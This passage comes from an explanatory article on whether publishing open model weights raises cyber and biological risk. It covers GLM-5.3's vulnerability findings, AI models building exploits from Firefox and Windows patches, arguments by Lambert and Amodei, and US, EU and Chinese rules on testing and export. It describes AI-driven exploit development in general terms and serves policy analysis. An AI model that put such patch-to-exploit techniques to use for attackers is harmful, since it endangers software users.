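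Hugging Face said that this isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The open-weight model might have made less difference if a hosted provider had already vetted the company's investigators, as OpenAI does for some defenders through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. But a company responding to a break-in can't wait for approval, and it may not want to send its passwords to anyone.

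When Z.AI launched GLM-5.3, it offered another kind of evidence, a public ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. According to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, only 53 were public at the time, and Z.AI was keeping the rest confidential while it notified the projects. The ledger is good evidence that these models can help defenders, but it is weaker evidence for publishing GLM-5.3's weights, because Z.AI compiled the list before it published them.

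Finding flaws also helps only if someone fixes them. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had used its hosted models to find and report 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects. It knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, about one in eight (Anthropic, 2026).

Open-source projects may publish a security fix before the update reaches users, and in the meantime attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. GLM-5.3 exploited this gap in Epoch AI's October 2026 Firefox study. One of the attacks let the attacker copy files from a user's computer after the user did nothing more than visit a web page.

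Hosted models could already turn patches into working exploits. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches, and eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, where it couldn't see the source code. Anthropic could choose who used that model, which isn't possible with GLM-5.3 because anyone can download it. If defenders use AI to write more fixes without delivering them any faster, they may also give attackers more patches to build exploits from.

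A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, nicknamed "Black October", made at least one defender of open weights less confident. A few weeks earlier, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, had argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of hacking ability that caused so much alarm about Mythos, and that little seemed to have changed in the month since GLM-5.3's release. He thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos's weights had been released in April.

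In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his earlier argument but admits to being nervous about it. He now doubts that "fine" was the right word for a period in which the whole industry will have to change how it works with software, at considerable expense. He also gives more credit to the people in AI safety who predicted instability but not disaster. He still thinks finding an exploit is only one step towards causing harm, because the Firefox attacker, for example, would also have to get people to visit the page.

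His original argument relied on about a month without obvious damage, which is a short time for attackers to learn to use a new model. But the rise in disclosures doesn't prove him wrong either. Defenders may have found many of those flaws first, so the increase can't show whether attackers or defenders gained more.

### Why biology may be different

Anthropic did not sign the July letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded three days later in a company post. He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

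His main example was biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years. He considers even Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines, a multi-year task. A model might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions. A software company, by contrast, can send a fix to every customer within hours, even if some are slow to install it.

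The number of defenders also matters. Almost every organisation with a computer needs to defend it, and a hosted provider can't vet them all. Far fewer groups develop vaccines or track outbreaks, so providers could give more of them special access to hosted models, and publishing the weights would add less. Open weights could still help laboratories in countries where providers don't offer their services, but the benefit of open weights in biology seems unlikely to match the possible harm from a model that could substantially help someone start a pandemic.

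Amodei acknowledges that testing should determine how much risk open models add, and he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights, but the company sells hosted models and would benefit from restrictions on free competitors. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that both Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. These interests are a reason to examine Amodei's argument closely, but his point about how long biological defence takes doesn't depend on his motives.

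### What the law requires

In July 2024 NTIA advised the US government not to restrict open weights for the time being. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions, according to The Decoder's *U.S. government advised not to restrict open-source AI models for now*, and recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the balance of risks and benefits changed. That advice was reasonable for the models of 2024, but they couldn't have done what GLM-5.3 did with the Firefox fixes.

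US federal policy still doesn't appear to require any safety test before a developer publishes weights. An executive order in June 2026 set up voluntary government testing of leading models. In August the White House told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would be exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the exemption seems to cover American open-weight models too. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and a summary of their risk assessment for each new frontier model, however they release it.

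Government experts can test a model before its weights are released if the developer hosts it first. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, which gave UK AISI and CAISI up to 11 days to test it before the planned release of its weights, though the decision to release them remained Moonshot's.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*). The Act exempts some open-source models from certain paperwork, but not those it classes as posing a systemic risk. It doesn't require developers to get a regulator's approval before they publish weights.

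In China, the national standards body TC260 recommends, but does not legally require, that developers and open-source communities work together to disclose risks and define prohibited uses. In October 2026, the government also proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. The draft was still open for public comment when Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the final rules counted publishing weights as an export, they could affect models that are good at finding vulnerabilities, including those that Chinese companies promote as tools for defenders.

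A government that made testing mandatory would also need a way to stop people from using models that failed. Critics object that a ban would stop only law-abiding companies, because weights spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on big cloud services, which American law can reach. He compares a banned model to other illegal goods on the dark web, which are still available but much less convenient to get. He concedes that reaching services outside US jurisdiction would require international cooperation, particularly with China.

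A ban would probably deter casual users, but platforms would have to recognise a banned model even after someone had renamed or altered it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that platforms such as Hugging Face already struggle to identify and remove models that break their own rules. A ban would work best if it took effect before the developer published the weights, because only one company would then have to comply.
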